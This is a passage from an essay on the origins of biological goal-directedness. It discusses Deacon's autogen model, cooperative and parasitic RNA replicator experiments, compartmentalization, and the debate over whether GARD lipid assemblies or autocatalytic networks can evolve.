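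The third charge is that both accounts overlook the tendency of self-organizing processes to destroy the conditions they need. García-Valdecasas relies here on the principle of maximum entropy production, according to which such processes use up the available differences in energy or concentration as fast as their constraints allow. Physicists dispute the principle, and Froese and colleagues cite a study of fluid convection as a counterexample. But Deacon and colleagues say their argument doesn't depend on the principle and requires only that a self-organizing process consumes what drives it and has no means of stopping.

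This seems fair as a criticism of early autopoiesis, which paid little attention to energy. Moreno and Mossio made the same complaint, and they hold that constraints control the flow of energy and matter on which an organism depends. Still, their definition of closure requires constraints to maintain one another, not to limit one another, so a network could have closure and still exhaust its supplies at full speed. The requirement of mutual limitation is the autogen's most useful addition to the organizational account, and defenders of that account could accept it without giving up closure.

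### Missing link or phase transition?

García-Valdecasas describes the arrival of teleology as a "radical phase transition" from processes that use up their resources as fast as they can to a system that limits this use and so preserves itself. Sherman and Deacon (2007), in *Teleology for the Perplexed*, had described the same system as a "missing link" between nonliving and living things.

The two descriptions are compatible if one concerns life and the other goal-directedness. Sherman and Deacon say that an autocell, which has no genes and no continuous metabolism, is not alive. It could therefore be halfway to life and still be fully goal-directed. They too describe emergence as a kind of phase shift, and claim that autocells cross the line at which value appears. But elsewhere they credit the autocell only with "protoqualities" of purpose, and warn against theories of emergence that leap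 over gaps. By 2023 Deacon was calling the same system, now named the autogen, genuinely teleological, so either the earlier description was too cautious or the later one is too confident.

Imperfect autogens are a good test for a sharp transition. Suppose a shell closes around 20 molecules of A and 20 of B but leaks, so each molecule has a 50% chance of escaping each day. The autogen can restart only if at least one molecule of each type is left when the shell breaks.

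| Days before the shell breaks | Average share of catalysts left | Chance that it can restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 2% |

The leak hardly matters if shells usually break after a day, but it is nearly always fatal if they last a week. The device does not suddenly become an autogen at any point between these two cases. Even an unfinished shell can help a little, because a loose sheet of by-product slows the catalysts' drift.

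If a shell admits substrate but retains the catalysts, the reaction inside it need never stop. Such a system is closer to a cell, and Deacon and colleagues argue that it needs much more regulation. Substrate must enter and waste must leave at suitable rates, and the container has to grow in step with its contents. If the volume doubles and the shape stays the same, the surface must grow by about 59 percent. They think autopoiesis takes this regulation for granted. The impermeable shell avoids the problem because it stops all of these processes.

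The catalysts multiply only above a threshold strength, which is k = 0.2 in the equation above when s = 10 and d = 2. But the growth rate, k·s − d, passes smoothly through zero as k increases, and the threshold depends on how much substrate the surroundings supply. Even well above the threshold, a weaker catalyst makes by-product more slowly, so more of the by-product drifts away before a shell can close.

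Larger sets of catalysts are also harder to enclose completely. Sherman and Deacon expect many shells to close around an incomplete set. If a shell traps ten molecules at random from two equally common kinds, it almost always gets both. With ten equally common kinds, only about one such shell in 2,800 gets them all, and a shell needs to trap about 44 molecules for a 90 percent chance of doing so. These cases support gradual emergence better than a radical break. The reversal that García-Valdecasas describes is real in a perfect autogen, but a system can limit its own reactions and retain its parts to almost any degree.

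### A simulation, but no laboratory autogen

Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon (2016), in *Exploring Constraint*, simulated the autogen in a program called the Autogenic Automaton. They compared the two self-organizing processes when linked and when running separately. Their main finding was that the link creates a second-order constraint, which can resist dissipation and reappear in new material. This is evidence that the logic works when a programmer supplies suitable components, but it can't show that real molecules would behave this way.

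No laboratory appears to have made a complete autogen. Sherman and Deacon called it "no more than a theoretical entity" in 2007, and *Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) still describes the model as detailed enough to build. Both halves exist separately, in sets of molecules that catalyze one another's formation and in virus shells that assemble themselves. The missing piece is a catalytic set whose by-product forms a shell around it that is tight enough to hold the catalysts but weak enough to break now and then.

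Even a successful experiment might not settle how autogens could arise. Sherman and Deacon criticize researchers who build primitive cells from the parts of modern ones, because evolution has already shaped those parts to work together. They compare these researchers to a forgetful watchmaker who reassembles a watch and concludes that watches fall together by accident. An autogen made from virus proteins would be open to the same objection.

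### Is a closed shell pursuing anything?

Sherman and Deacon regard the inactivity of a closed autogen as a strength, because it lets the autogen survive an interruption in its energy supply that would put out a flame. But a closed shell needs no flow of energy to stay as it is, so its state doesn't meet Heylighen's definition of a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium. Froese and colleagues object that self-organizing processes run as fast as they can, while the autogen goes to the other extreme and tends toward complete stasis unless something outside disturbs it. They note that Deacon kept the model simple by leaving out any ability to initiate behavior.

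Inactivity alone doesn't rule out a goal. A thermostat leaves the heating off while the room is at 20 degrees, but it keeps measuring the temperature and will respond if the room cools. The basic autogen has nothing like a sensor. Its shell breaks by chance, and is as likely to break in a solution with few raw materials as in one with many. A closed shell seems to have the capacity to rebuild itself without pursuing anything. Even an unbreakable shell, which would preserve the relation between A and B perfectly, would never act to preserve it. If the autogen has a goal at all, it pursues that goal only while it is open and reacting.

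Deacon and colleagues propose a variant with a better claim to being goal-directed. Substrate molecules in the solution stick to its shell and weaken it, so the shell is more likely to break where there is substrate for the catalysts to use. This variant therefore responds to a difference in its surroundings that affects its survival. It does so with very little machinery, although it can't search for substrate as a bacterium can.

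The advantage of such a shell depends on inheritance. Suppose 40 percent of ordinary shells break with enough substrate nearby, and each of these breaks leaves two complete autogens on average. Each autogen then leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and the lineage dies out. If sensitive shells raise the rate to 60 percent, the average rises to 1.2 successors and the lineage can grow. But a new autogen makes sensitive shells only if it receives the catalyst that produces the right by-product. If only two thirds of the offspring receive that catalyst, each sensitive autogen leaves an average of 0.8 sensitive successors, and the variant disappears. With these numbers, the variant spreads only if more than five sixths of the offspring inherit the catalyst.

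## RNA fragments that cooperate and the parasites that exploit them

Nobody has built an autogen, but chemists have demonstrated internal cooperation among RNA molecules in the laboratory. Each molecule helps to produce or preserve others, so the whole system lasts longer than its parts could alone. The experiments also show that a molecule that benefits from the others without contributing can easily destroy the system.

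### Ribozymes that assemble one another

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit called nucleotides. Some RNA chains, called ribozymes, fold into shapes that act as catalysts. One ribozyme, from the bacterium *Azoarcus*, is about 200 nucleotides long. If chemists cut it into pieces, the pieces bind loosely to each other and can still join other pieces into a complete chain. The ribozyme recognizes a piece by matching its guide, three nucleotides near one end of the ribozyme, to a three-nucleotide target on the piece.

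Vaidya, Manapat and colleagues (2012), in *Spontaneous network formation among cooperative RNA replicators*, used the guides and targets to control which ribozymes assembled which. They varied the middle nucleotide of each, which gives 16 combinations, and cut the ribozyme at one of three places, which makes 48 variants. They called a variant selfish if its guide matched its own target, because it assembles more of itself. In their cooperative system, the first ribozyme assembled the second, the second assembled the third, and the third assembled the first. Cooperative networks also formed when the researchers mixed fragments without choosing the partners.

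The selfish ribozymes grew faster than the cooperative ones in separate tubes, but the cooperative ones grew faster when both were in the same tube. According to the review *Hypercycle*, the selfish ribozymes became part of the cooperative network and supported its growth.

A simple model shows how that could reverse the result. Let S be the amount of selfish ribozyme and C the amount of cooperative ribozyme, and suppose that the selfish kind also assembles the cooperative kind:

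dS/dt = 2S

dC/dt = C + 2S

When grown alone, S grows twice as fast as C. When they grow together, the ratio C/S changes at the rate 2 − C/S, so it settles at 2 whatever the starting amounts. The rates are invented, but the example shows that cooperators can outnumber S without being more efficient. In this model they do so because they receive help that they don't return, even though they are called "cooperative".

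*A formal model of autocatalytic sets emerging in an RNA replicator system* (2012) treats the ribozymes as an autocatalytic set and also reproduces the cooperative system outcompeting an equivalent selfish one. But the result may not carry over to other RNAs. In *Prebiotic RNA Network Formation*, Mathis, Ramprasad and colleagues (2017) modeled groups of three *Azoarcus* variants and found that this ribozyme's measured reaction rates favor cooperation, which did less well with other distributions of rates.

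The ribozymes also join pieces that chemists have already made and can't copy a sequence one nucleotide at a time. In National Geographic's *A network of molecules, building each other at the dawn of life*, the biochemist Nick Lane said that making RNA takes a lot of energy and that early networks would have needed help from minerals and other chemicals. He suspected that such "dirty" catalysis would disrupt tidy RNA networks, and thought the experiment too clean to mean much for the early Earth. That is a good objection to treating the experiment as a history of early life, but it doesn't affect what the experiment shows about cooperation.

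### The hypercycle and its parasites

Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a different kind of cooperative cycle in the 1970s to solve a problem with copying errors. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) derives the problem from a simple model. If a sequence copies itself at rate f_m and its mutants copy themselves at a lower rate f, the sequence survives only if the chance that a copy contains an error is below 1 − f/f_m. A sequence that copies itself twice as fast as its mutants must therefore produce perfect copies more than half the time. If copying introduces an average of one error per hundred nucleotides, that sequence can be at most 68 nucleotides long, which is much too short to encode an enzyme that would copy it more accurately.

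Eigen and Schuster's solution, the hypercycle, divides the information among several short replicators arranged in a loop, each of which copies itself with help from the one before it. Because each member is the template for its own copies, its partners can't bring it back if it disappears. In the *Azoarcus* network, by contrast, which the *Hypercycle* review classifies as a collectively autocatalytic set, a ribozyme can form from its pieces even if no copy of it exists yet.

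In the smallest hypercycle, two replicators with shares x₁ and x₂ of the population grow at their own rates, r₁ and r₂, and also help each other with strength Γ:

dx₁/dt = r₁x₁ + Γx₁x₂ − Φx₁

dx₂/dt = r₂x₂ + Γx₁x₂ − Φx₂

Here Φ is an outflow that keeps the total constant. If r₁ is larger than r₂, the slower replicator survives only when Γ is greater than r₁ − r₂. Above that threshold, its share is (Γ − r₁ + r₂)/(2Γ), which rises smoothly from zero, so cooperation makes very little difference at first. With r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.2, the share is 8 percent at Γ = 0.12, 25 percent at 0.2 and 37.5 percent at 0.4. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* nevertheless treats the threshold as a sharp change from competition to cooperation.

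The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1979 that natural selection would not maintain such a cycle. Selection favors mutations that make a replicator better at receiving help, but not those that make it better at giving help, because the additional partners that result help the mutant's rivals as much as the mutant.

Suppose the first replicator helps both the second replicator and a parasite p, which helps neither of them. If the second replicator receives help with strength Γ, the parasite receives it with strength Γₚ, and all three grow only through help, then the ratio p/x₂ grows at the relative rate (Γₚ − Γ)x₁. A parasite that receives even slightly more help than the second replicator will gradually displace it. The first replicator then loses the help it depended on and eventually disappears, leaving the parasite without help as well.

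Parasites arise easily. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules*, a review, explains that most mutations in a ribozyme that copies RNA would destroy its activity without preventing other ribozymes from copying it. The inactive molecule can then lose more of its sequence, and shorter chains are usually copied faster. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and colleagues repeatedly copied the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the virus's replicase, the enzyme that copies its RNA. The molecules that were copied fastest took over, and 83 percent of the original sequence was lost.

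*Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* (2025) treats parasites as inevitable, because a ribozyme selective enough to copy only its own cycle would soon stop recognizing its mutated partners. In that model, hyperparasites, which exploit the parasites, can make the cycle more resistant.

### What compartments change

In a well-mixed solution, molecules that give no help have the same access to it as those that do. Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter proposed the stochastic corrector model in 1987 as a way around this problem. As *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* describes it, small groups of molecules grow to a fixed size inside compartments. Each compartment then divides, and its molecules go at random to the two daughter compartments.

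Suppose a compartment with three helpers and three parasites divides at random into two compartments of three molecules each. In one division out of ten, on average, all the helpers end up in one daughter and all the parasites in the other. If compartments with more helpers grow faster or survive better, the parasite-free one leaves more descendants. Parasites still multiply faster than helpers within each mixed compartment, so helpers survive only if selection among compartments is strong enough to make up for this.

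Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, tested a simpler version in which the compartments don't reproduce. They put a ribozyme inside an RNA that Qβ replicase can copy and supplied the replicase. The ribozyme cuts another RNA, which makes the solution glow orange. In each round, the RNAs replicated for three hours, and then the researchers pooled them and used a sample to start the next round. They compared three conditions:

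- In an undivided solution, the ribozyme disappeared by round 4, displaced by shorter parasites.
- In about a million tiny droplets, which the researchers pooled without sorting, it lasted somewhat longer but had nearly disappeared by round 7. Among droplets with replicated RNA, the share with active ribozyme fell from over 87 percent in round 1 to under 0.05 percent in round 9.
- When the researchers kept only the droplets that glowed brightly enough, over 86 percent of those with replicated RNA still had active ribozyme in round 9.

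The unsorted control droplets show that compartments alone only delayed the takeover. With sorting, the ribozyme could recover even when it started outnumbered. The researchers mixed one part ribozyme with four parts of a parasite that replicated 1.46 times as fast, and by the third round the ribozyme made up 92 percent of the RNA.

How well this works depends on how many RNAs start out in each droplet. With an average of 6.9 per droplet, the ribozyme's share in round 9 was 28 percent, but with 0.6 per droplet it was 83 percent. If half the RNAs in the pool are parasites, a ribozyme has about a 74 percent chance of being in a droplet without parasites when there are 0.6 RNAs per droplet, but only a 3 percent chance when there are 7.

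Sorting also changed which parasites became common. According to the researchers' model, the parasite that took over without sorting replicated 1.60 times as fast as the ribozyme, but the most common one with sorting replicated only 1.18 times as fast. A faster parasite left too little active ribozyme in its droplet for the droplet to pass the sort. The slower parasites therefore depended on the ribozyme for their survival, even though they contributed nothing to it.

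This experiment shows that cooperation can have lasting effects even when groups are short-lived and don't reproduce. Each group existed for only three hours, and no droplet had offspring, but a group could still affect later rounds because its RNAs went into the pool and those of other groups did not. Such lasting effects do require molecules that pass on their sequences and some process that favors successful groups.

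*Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) considers the case between complete pooling and reproducing compartments. Stirring may only partly mix the contents of droplets, so a new droplet keeps some of an old one's composition. The researchers built a model of this, compared it with an experiment on four RNA replicators, and measured how much more uniform the droplets become with stronger stirring. They concluded that this compositional memory plays a major role in the dynamics. Groups of replicators can therefore inherit some of their composition from earlier groups without machinery for dividing accurately.

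In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) discusses a model of protocells, simple cell-like compartments that reproduce, only some of which contain replicators. Helpful replicators make a protocell more likely to reproduce successfully, but copying them uses up its resources. When replicators copied themselves as fast as they could, the protocells that carried them died out, even if some of the replicators were helpful. When copying happened once per division, protocells with replicators outcompeted those without them, and eventually only helpful replicators remained. As in the stochastic corrector model, dividing the replicators randomly between daughters mattered because some daughters received only helpful ones. However, the modelers imposed the link between copying and division, and a real protocell would need some way to produce it.

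### From one RNA to five lineages

A group at the University of Tokyo has studied what happens when RNAs can evolve new ways of helping and exploiting one another. The original "host" RNA in its experiments carries instructions for the main part of Qβ replicase. A translation system of ribosomes and other *E. coli* components uses them to make the enzyme, which then copies the RNA. Parasites arise when a copy loses part of the replicase gene but keeps the ends that the enzyme recognizes. They can't make a replicase, so they depend on the hosts'.

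In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) extended an earlier experiment to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. In each round, the RNAs replicated in droplets for five hours. The researchers then diluted the droplets fivefold with new ones containing a fresh translation system, and stirred them hard so that they fused and split at random.

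A single kind of host gave rise to three lasting host lineages and two lasting parasite lineages. Until about round 190, the hosts' shares of the population fluctuated between undetectable and nearly 100 percent. After that, all five lineages coexisted fairly steadily. Two more runs, branched from the main one at round 76, also ended with several hosts and parasites coexisting, though with different mutations.

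To find out which RNAs depended on which, the researchers let one host make replicase while its RNA couldn't replicate, then stopped enzyme production and measured which RNAs the replicase copied. At round 120, the replicases of Hosts 1 and 2 each copied their own host's RNA but not the other's. By round 228, Host 2's replicase copied all five lineages. Host 1 could use it as well as its own, and Host 3 depended on it heavily. Only Host 2's replicase copied one of the parasites well, while the other parasite could use all three hosts' replicases.

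When the researchers started a new experiment with one RNA from each lineage, Host 3 soon disappeared, but the other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. In simulations, removing any of these four tended to eliminate others:

| Removed | Lost as a result | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host 1 | Generalist parasite | The specialist outcompetes it |
| Host 2 | Specialist parasite | Nothing else can copy it well |
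| Specialist parasite | Host 1 | Host 2, freed of a burden, outcompetes it |
| Generalist parasite | Host 2, then the specialist | Host 1 outcompetes Host 2, and the specialist loses its copier |

The researchers could confirm only the second row by experiment, because the other RNAs soon reappeared after removal, through contamination or new mutations.

The third row suggests that components can be interdependent without cooperating. The specialist parasite gives nothing to Host 2, which copies it, but it keeps Host 1 in existence by slowing down Host 1's rival. If helping to preserve another component were enough for cooperation, this parasite would count as cooperating. I don't think it should, because Host 1 needs the parasite only because Host 2 is there, whereas an enzyme in a cell needs ribosomes whether or not it has rivals. Host 2 can also copy itself, so it could presumably last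 without the rest of the network, at least until new parasites appeared.

This interdependence may still help networks grow. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, a 2022 follow-up, found that a host and a parasite, or two hosts and a parasite, could coexist under a wider range of conditions than two hosts alone. This suggests that networks could grow by gaining parasites as well as partners.

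The network's stability also depends on how the experimenters run the system. Yukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, moved part of the evolved population into an automated flow reactor, which diluted the droplets more often. Over 5,000 hours and about 1,600 generations, the population lost diversity and frequently went extinct. They attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter time for replication between dilutions, and the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and the dominance of hosts that replicated poorly. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) instead emphasizes more frequent mixing. The reactor changed both replication time and mixing frequency, but tests of how RNA clones replicate together more directly support the explanation based on replication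 time.

Two cooperating RNAs can also evolve into a single molecule that carries both genes, a primitive chromosome, as Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023) showed in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*. The longer molecule takes more time to copy, but it keeps the genes together when a compartment divides. Suppose a compartment contains two copies of each gene, and each molecule goes to either daughter at random. A given daughter has a 44 percent chance of lacking at least one gene if the genes are separate, but a 25 percent chance if they are linked. Linkage also removes much of the conflict between the genes, since neither can multiply without the other.

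### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that we can properly treat something as an agent only if its parts have unity of purpose. A review of his 2018 book on agents and goals in evolution, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares this with the psychological unity we assume when we explain a person's actions by what they want. For evolved things, the shared goal is usually the fitness of the whole organism. Genes and groups are less likely than organisms to have this unity, so they are less reliable candidates for agency.

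RNA molecules have no purposes in the ordinary sense, so this condition must be reworded to apply to them. One reasonable version is that a change that helps one component multiply should also help the others. The linked genes largely meet this version, because copying one means copying the other. But a mutation that helps the specialist parasite replicate faster leaves Host 2 with fewer resources.

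The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann use two axes, one for cooperation among a thing's parts and one for conflict. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* summarizes their view as a matter of degree, in which more cooperation and less conflict make something more of an organism, however its parts are inherited. On these axes, the RNA systems are quite far apart:

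| System | Cooperation | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three cooperative *Azoarcus* ribozymes | High, since each assembles the next | Low, because the chemists chose the fragments |
| Ribozyme and parasites, unsorted droplets | Almost none | High |
| Ribozyme and parasites, sorted droplets | One-sided, since the ribozyme gets parasites through the sort | Moderate, because fast parasites fail the sort |
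| Five evolved lineages | Partial, and mostly from Host 2 | High, but fairly balanced |
| Two linked genes | High | Low between the two genes |

*Contextual organismality* objects that placing a group at a single point treats it as static. The RNA experiments support this objection, because the same ribozyme and parasites belong at different points depending on whether anyone sorts the droplets, and the five lineages took hundreds of hours to reach theirs.

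Low conflict also isn't enough to give a system a goal. The *Azoarcus* ribozymes have little conflict partly because they have few opportunities for it. The chemists supply the fragments, so a useless ribozyme can't multiply its own pieces and take over as a parasite would. Unity of purpose means more in a system where parts could exploit one another and something in the system prevents it.

### Whose goal is served?

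In the sorting experiment, the goal belongs to the researchers. The orange glow does nothing for the RNAs except get their droplet past the sorter. If the researchers had kept the dark droplets and thrown away the bright ones, the same RNAs in the same solution would have evolved toward losing the ribozyme. Matsumura and colleagues point out that selection could happen in nature without a sorter if groups with more functional molecules contributed more RNA to the next round. A ribozyme that copied RNA would have this effect, but theirs didn't copy anything.

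The Tokyo experiments come closer to a goal that the system itself determines, because nobody chose which RNAs to keep. An RNA had to multiply fivefold per round, on average, to withstand the dilution, and the RNAs' own interactions determined which could. But it is hard to find an individual that might have the goal. The droplets don't last, because they fuse and split every round, and the lineages that do last compete with one another. The RNAs also depend on ribosomes that they don't make or maintain, and the researchers supply the translation system, the droplets and the stirring.

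Replacing the supplied enzymes with RNA would remove part of this dependence. Koonin reports that researchers have recently evolved a ribozyme of only 45 nucleotides that copies RNA and can add many nucleotides without letting go of the chain. A set of RNAs that used such a ribozyme to copy one another and also helped maintain the compartment that kept parasites in check would be a stronger case for an intrinsic goal, but no set of RNAs in these experiments does both.

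## Lipid assemblies: how much inheritance gives a goal effects

An RNA molecule can pass its sequence to its copies, so a useful change can outlast the molecule in which it first occurred. Lipids have no sequence to copy, so when a cluster of mixed lipids splits in two, it can pass on only the proportions of its different lipids. Researchers have argued since 2010 about whether this is enough inheritance for natural selection to work on. Their argument helps to show how much inheritance a goal needs to have lasting effects.

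### Inheriting a mixture

Doron Lancet and his colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel study this question with a computer model called GARD, short for "graded autocatalysis replication domain". As Lancet, Zidovetzki and Markovitch (2018), in *Systems protobiology*, explain, its molecules are amphiphiles, which resemble soap in having one end that attracts water and another that repels it. In water they gather into small clusters. Molecules in the model only join a cluster or leave it, and those already inside speed up both. The number of molecules of each type changes according to

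dnᵢ/dt = (kρᵢN − k′nᵢ) · (1 + (1/N) Σⱼ βᵢⱼnⱼ)

where

- nᵢ is the number of molecules of type i in the assembly, and N is the total number of all types;
- ρᵢ is the concentration of type i in the surrounding water, which stays constant;
- k and k′ set how fast molecules join and leave without help;
- βᵢⱼ is how strongly molecules of type j speed up the joining and leaving of type i;
- Σⱼ means adding up over all the types.

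The first bracket gives the rate without help, and the second multiplies it. For example, if type j makes up a tenth of the assembly, βᵢⱼ is 50, and nothing else helps type i, the second bracket equals 1 + 5 = 6, so type i joins and leaves six times as fast.

When the assembly reaches a maximum size, it splits at random into two equal halves, and each half grows again. The halves will resemble the original only if the assembly has kept the same proportions of lipids while growing. A living cell similarly doubles its contents before dividing. Lancet and colleagues found that certain mixtures, which they call composomes, keep their proportions fairly well through several rounds of growth and splitting.

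A constructed example with four lipids shows what such an assembly can inherit. Suppose A and B help each other to join, C and D help each other equally strongly, and there is no other help. All four are equally common in the water, and none of them leaves. Each βᵢⱼ is then either zero or some strength β. By symmetry, the assembly tends toward equal amounts of all four. If one pair starts out more common than the other, the fraction of this imbalance that remains after the assembly doubles is

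h = 2^(−4/(4 + β))

| Strength of help, β | Imbalance between the pairs that remains | Share of A and B after one doubling, starting from A and B alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% |
| 100 | 97% | 99% |

Random splitting scatters the daughters around these values without changing the average. An imbalance between A and B fades much faster, because whichever is more common helps the other catch up. When β is 10, only 30 percent of the imbalance remains after each doubling. This assembly therefore mainly inherits which cooperating pair dominates it.

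In most GARD simulations, researchers draw the β values from a log-normal distribution. With the usual settings, half the values are below 0.02, but about one in a hundred is above 200. If researchers draw the values from a bell curve instead, the assemblies don't inherit their mixtures, because all the molecules help one another about equally and no distinct groups form.

The uneven values also cause a problem. An assembly of A and B picks up a few C's and D's by chance. If β for A and B were 10, and C and D helped each other a hundred times as strongly, about nine tenths of the molecules added by the time the assembly had doubled would be C's and D's. Good inheritance requires some groups to be much more cooperative than random mixtures, but no single group to be much more cooperative than the rest.

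### Is the copying accurate enough?

The first detailed attack on GARD came from Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos (2010), in *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios*. They simplified the model to ten kinds of lipid and assemblies that grow from three molecules to six and then split in half. This gives 220 possible starting assemblies, few enough to calculate how often each one produces every other. They put these rates into the equation that Eigen had used for sequences copied with errors:

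dXₖ/dt = rₖXₖ + Σₗ μₖₗXₗ − EXₖ

Here Xₖ is the share of the population with mixture k, rₖ is the rate at which mixture k produces exact copies of itself, and μₖₗ is the rate at which a different mixture l produces mixture k through copying errors. E keeps the shares adding up to one.

When RNA copies itself, a copy with one error is more likely than a copy with two, so most offspring closely resemble their parents. Vasas and colleagues found no such pattern among the lipid mixtures. The most common mixture in their model arose from other mixtures more often than from its own copying, so how common it was provided only weak evidence of how well it reproduced.

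Small size makes accurate copying especially hard. Suppose an assembly of two A's and one B grows perfectly, to four A's and two B's. If it then splits at random into equal halves, each daughter has only a 60 percent chance of getting the original mixture. By the error-threshold rule for RNA, a mixture copied this accurately would have to grow at least 1.67 times as fast as its rivals to survive by its own copying. It could still remain in the population if its rivals often turned into it by mistake, but selection would then have little effect on how common it was.

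To test selection directly, Vasas and colleagues chose a target mixture and made assemblies grow faster the more they resembled it. They measured resemblance on a scale from 0, for mixtures with no molecules in common, to 1, for identical proportions. For example, a mixture of two A molecules and one B scores 0.8 when compared with a mixture of one A and two B's. The first target ranked 196th of the 220 mixtures. Selection made it 20.6 percent more common, but it rose only a few places in the ranking, and the population grew just 0.7 percent faster. The researchers concluded that selection could not maintain fitter mixtures.

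Lancet's group replied that the test had used the wrong kind of target. *Is pre-Darwinian evolution plausible?* reports that the group's simulations showed a substantial response when the target was a composome instead of an arbitrary mixture. The reply makes sense for the mixture ranked 196th, since selection can't do much with something that the assemblies hardly ever reproduce. But Vasas and colleagues had also tried a target that ranked fifth, so not all their targets were rare. In 2018, Lancet and colleagues added that changes in the surrounding chemicals favored different composomes, which they described as evidence that GARD assemblies can evolve.

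The critics were not persuaded. In *Primordial evolvability*, Vasas, Fernando and colleagues (2015) reported that repeating the simulations many times and changing the model's scale made no difference. They attributed the problem to the log-normal distribution. The molecules that receive the most help tend to dominate an assembly, and most of them give little help to the molecules that brought them in. This resembles the parasite problem in RNA, except that these lipids don't need to evolve to cause it.

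The two sides are partly talking about different things. Lancet's group has fairly good evidence that selection can change which of the composomes already favored by the chemistry is common, but the critics are asking for evidence that it can produce something new. They argue that this requires reactions that make and break chemical bonds, because a cluster that only takes in ready-made lipids has too few possibilities. Lancet and colleagues have since taken a step toward this with a preliminary version of GARD in which lipids also catalyze chemical changes in one another.

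Some of the disagreement may also come from the settings researchers chose. The review *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* suggests that they may have overlooked the effects of system size or explored too few parameter values. Three-molecule assemblies do seem a poor basis for conclusions about much larger ones. Experiments can't yet settle the matter. *Protobiotic Systems Chemistry Analyzed by Molecular Dynamics*, which is sympathetic to GARD, acknowledges that experimenters have yet to show that real lipid clusters keep their proportions as they grow, or pass them on when they split. To show this, they would have to track the composition of individual microscopic clusters, which present methods mostly can't do.

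### Inheriting a core

If a mixture can't be inherited reliably, a system might instead inherit the ability to make it. Some of the same critics, working with Kauffman, explored this possibility in chemistry where molecules react to form new ones. In *Evolution before genes*, Vasas, Fernando and colleagues (2012) divided an autocatalytic set into cores and their peripheries. In a core, every molecule directly or indirectly helps produce every other. The periphery consists of molecules that the core produces but that can't produce the core.

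This means copying can be much less precise. A daughter compartment that receives even one molecule of a core can rebuild the whole core and then its periphery, whatever the original proportions were. If a parent contains ten molecules of a core, and each is equally likely to go to either daughter, a given daughter receives none of them only once in 1,024 splits on average.

A core that is always present gives selection nothing to choose between, however. Vasas and colleagues simulated three kinds of network inside compartments that grow and divide:

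- Ordinary autocatalytic sets always had a single core and settled into a single state, so there were no alternatives to select.
- Sets in which some molecules destroyed others had several attractors, but they usually moved between them, or settled into one, regardless of which one selection favored.
- Sets in which rare uncatalyzed reactions introduced new molecules occasionally gained a separate core, and selection could change how common that core was.

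The second result matters for any theory that identifies goals with attractors, because it shows that a network can have several stable states without being able to pass on the one that works best. The third kind of network was rare. A network gained a lasting new core in only five of 460 simulations of 30,000 steps each.

Vasas and colleagues used one such network to test selection in a population of 100 compartments. Compartments with the extra core grew faster and became the majority. When compartments without the extra core were given a 1 percent growth advantage, they became the majority instead. The response to selection was much clearer than the one Vasas and colleagues had found in GARD, though they chose a favorable network and programmed the compartments to divide.

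Each core carries only one bit of inherited information, because a compartment either has the core or doesn't. Ten independent cores would allow at most 1,024 combinations, whereas an RNA molecule of ten nucleotides has more than a million possible sequences. Vasas and colleagues therefore thought that such networks could evolve to a limited extent but probably not indefinitely.

In *Darwinian properties and their trade-offs in autocatalytic RNA reaction networks* (2021), Sandeep Ameta and colleagues looked for the conditions of evolution in real molecules. They put fragments of the *Azoarcus* ribozyme into droplets, where the fragments assembled into thousands of different cooperative networks, and sequenced the contents to measure how much of each RNA had formed. Networks with more catalytic connections generally grew more. Adding a new catalyst changed the mixture most in networks with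 few connections. There is therefore a trade-off between preserving a mixture and varying it. The team measured how a network's composition responds to a new catalyst, which affects inheritance, but did not follow a line of droplets through many generations.

### Could networks improve without selection?

In all these proposals, inheritance matters because selection needs it. Gabora and Steel (2021), in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, argue that a group of autocatalytic networks can improve step by step without selection or reproduction. In their model, which they apply to culture as well as early life, the networks start identical, and none is born or dies. One network encounters a new molecule, which sets off reactions that make a useful product. The product leaks out, and the other networks take it up. One of them then turns it into a better product, which spreads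 in the same way.

If products spread much faster than new ones appear, the networks all improve while remaining almost identical. Gabora and Steel also show that sharing allows longer chains of improvement. When N networks share their products, the longest chains grow at least in proportion to √N, so a group a hundred times larger should have chains about ten times as long. Without sharing, the longest chain grows only about as fast as log N.

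Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024), in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, object that the model produces improvement only because it leaves out everything harmful. Every new product is better than the last by assumption, and nothing breaks down. They compare this to an infection spreading through a population where nobody recovers. When they added degradation and imperfect copying to their own simulation, beneficial changes no longer accumulated.

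In their reply, *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization*, Gabora and Steel (2024) deny that they exclude harmful changes. They argue that harmful molecules are less likely to become part of a stable network, and that their critics' simulation contains no autocatalytic networks. They also describe a network that at first needs an outside molecule to start one of its reactions, but later makes its own catalyst for that reaction and can do without the outside molecule.

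That example shows how a network could become more durable without selection. It doesn't answer the main objection, though, because a molecule can join a network without benefiting it, as parasitic RNAs readily do. Gabora and Steel also point out that an autocatalytic set remains one whatever molecules and reactions join it, but a set can meet the definition while it is dying out. Their model shows how a useful change can spread without reproduction, but not why the changes should continue to be useful.

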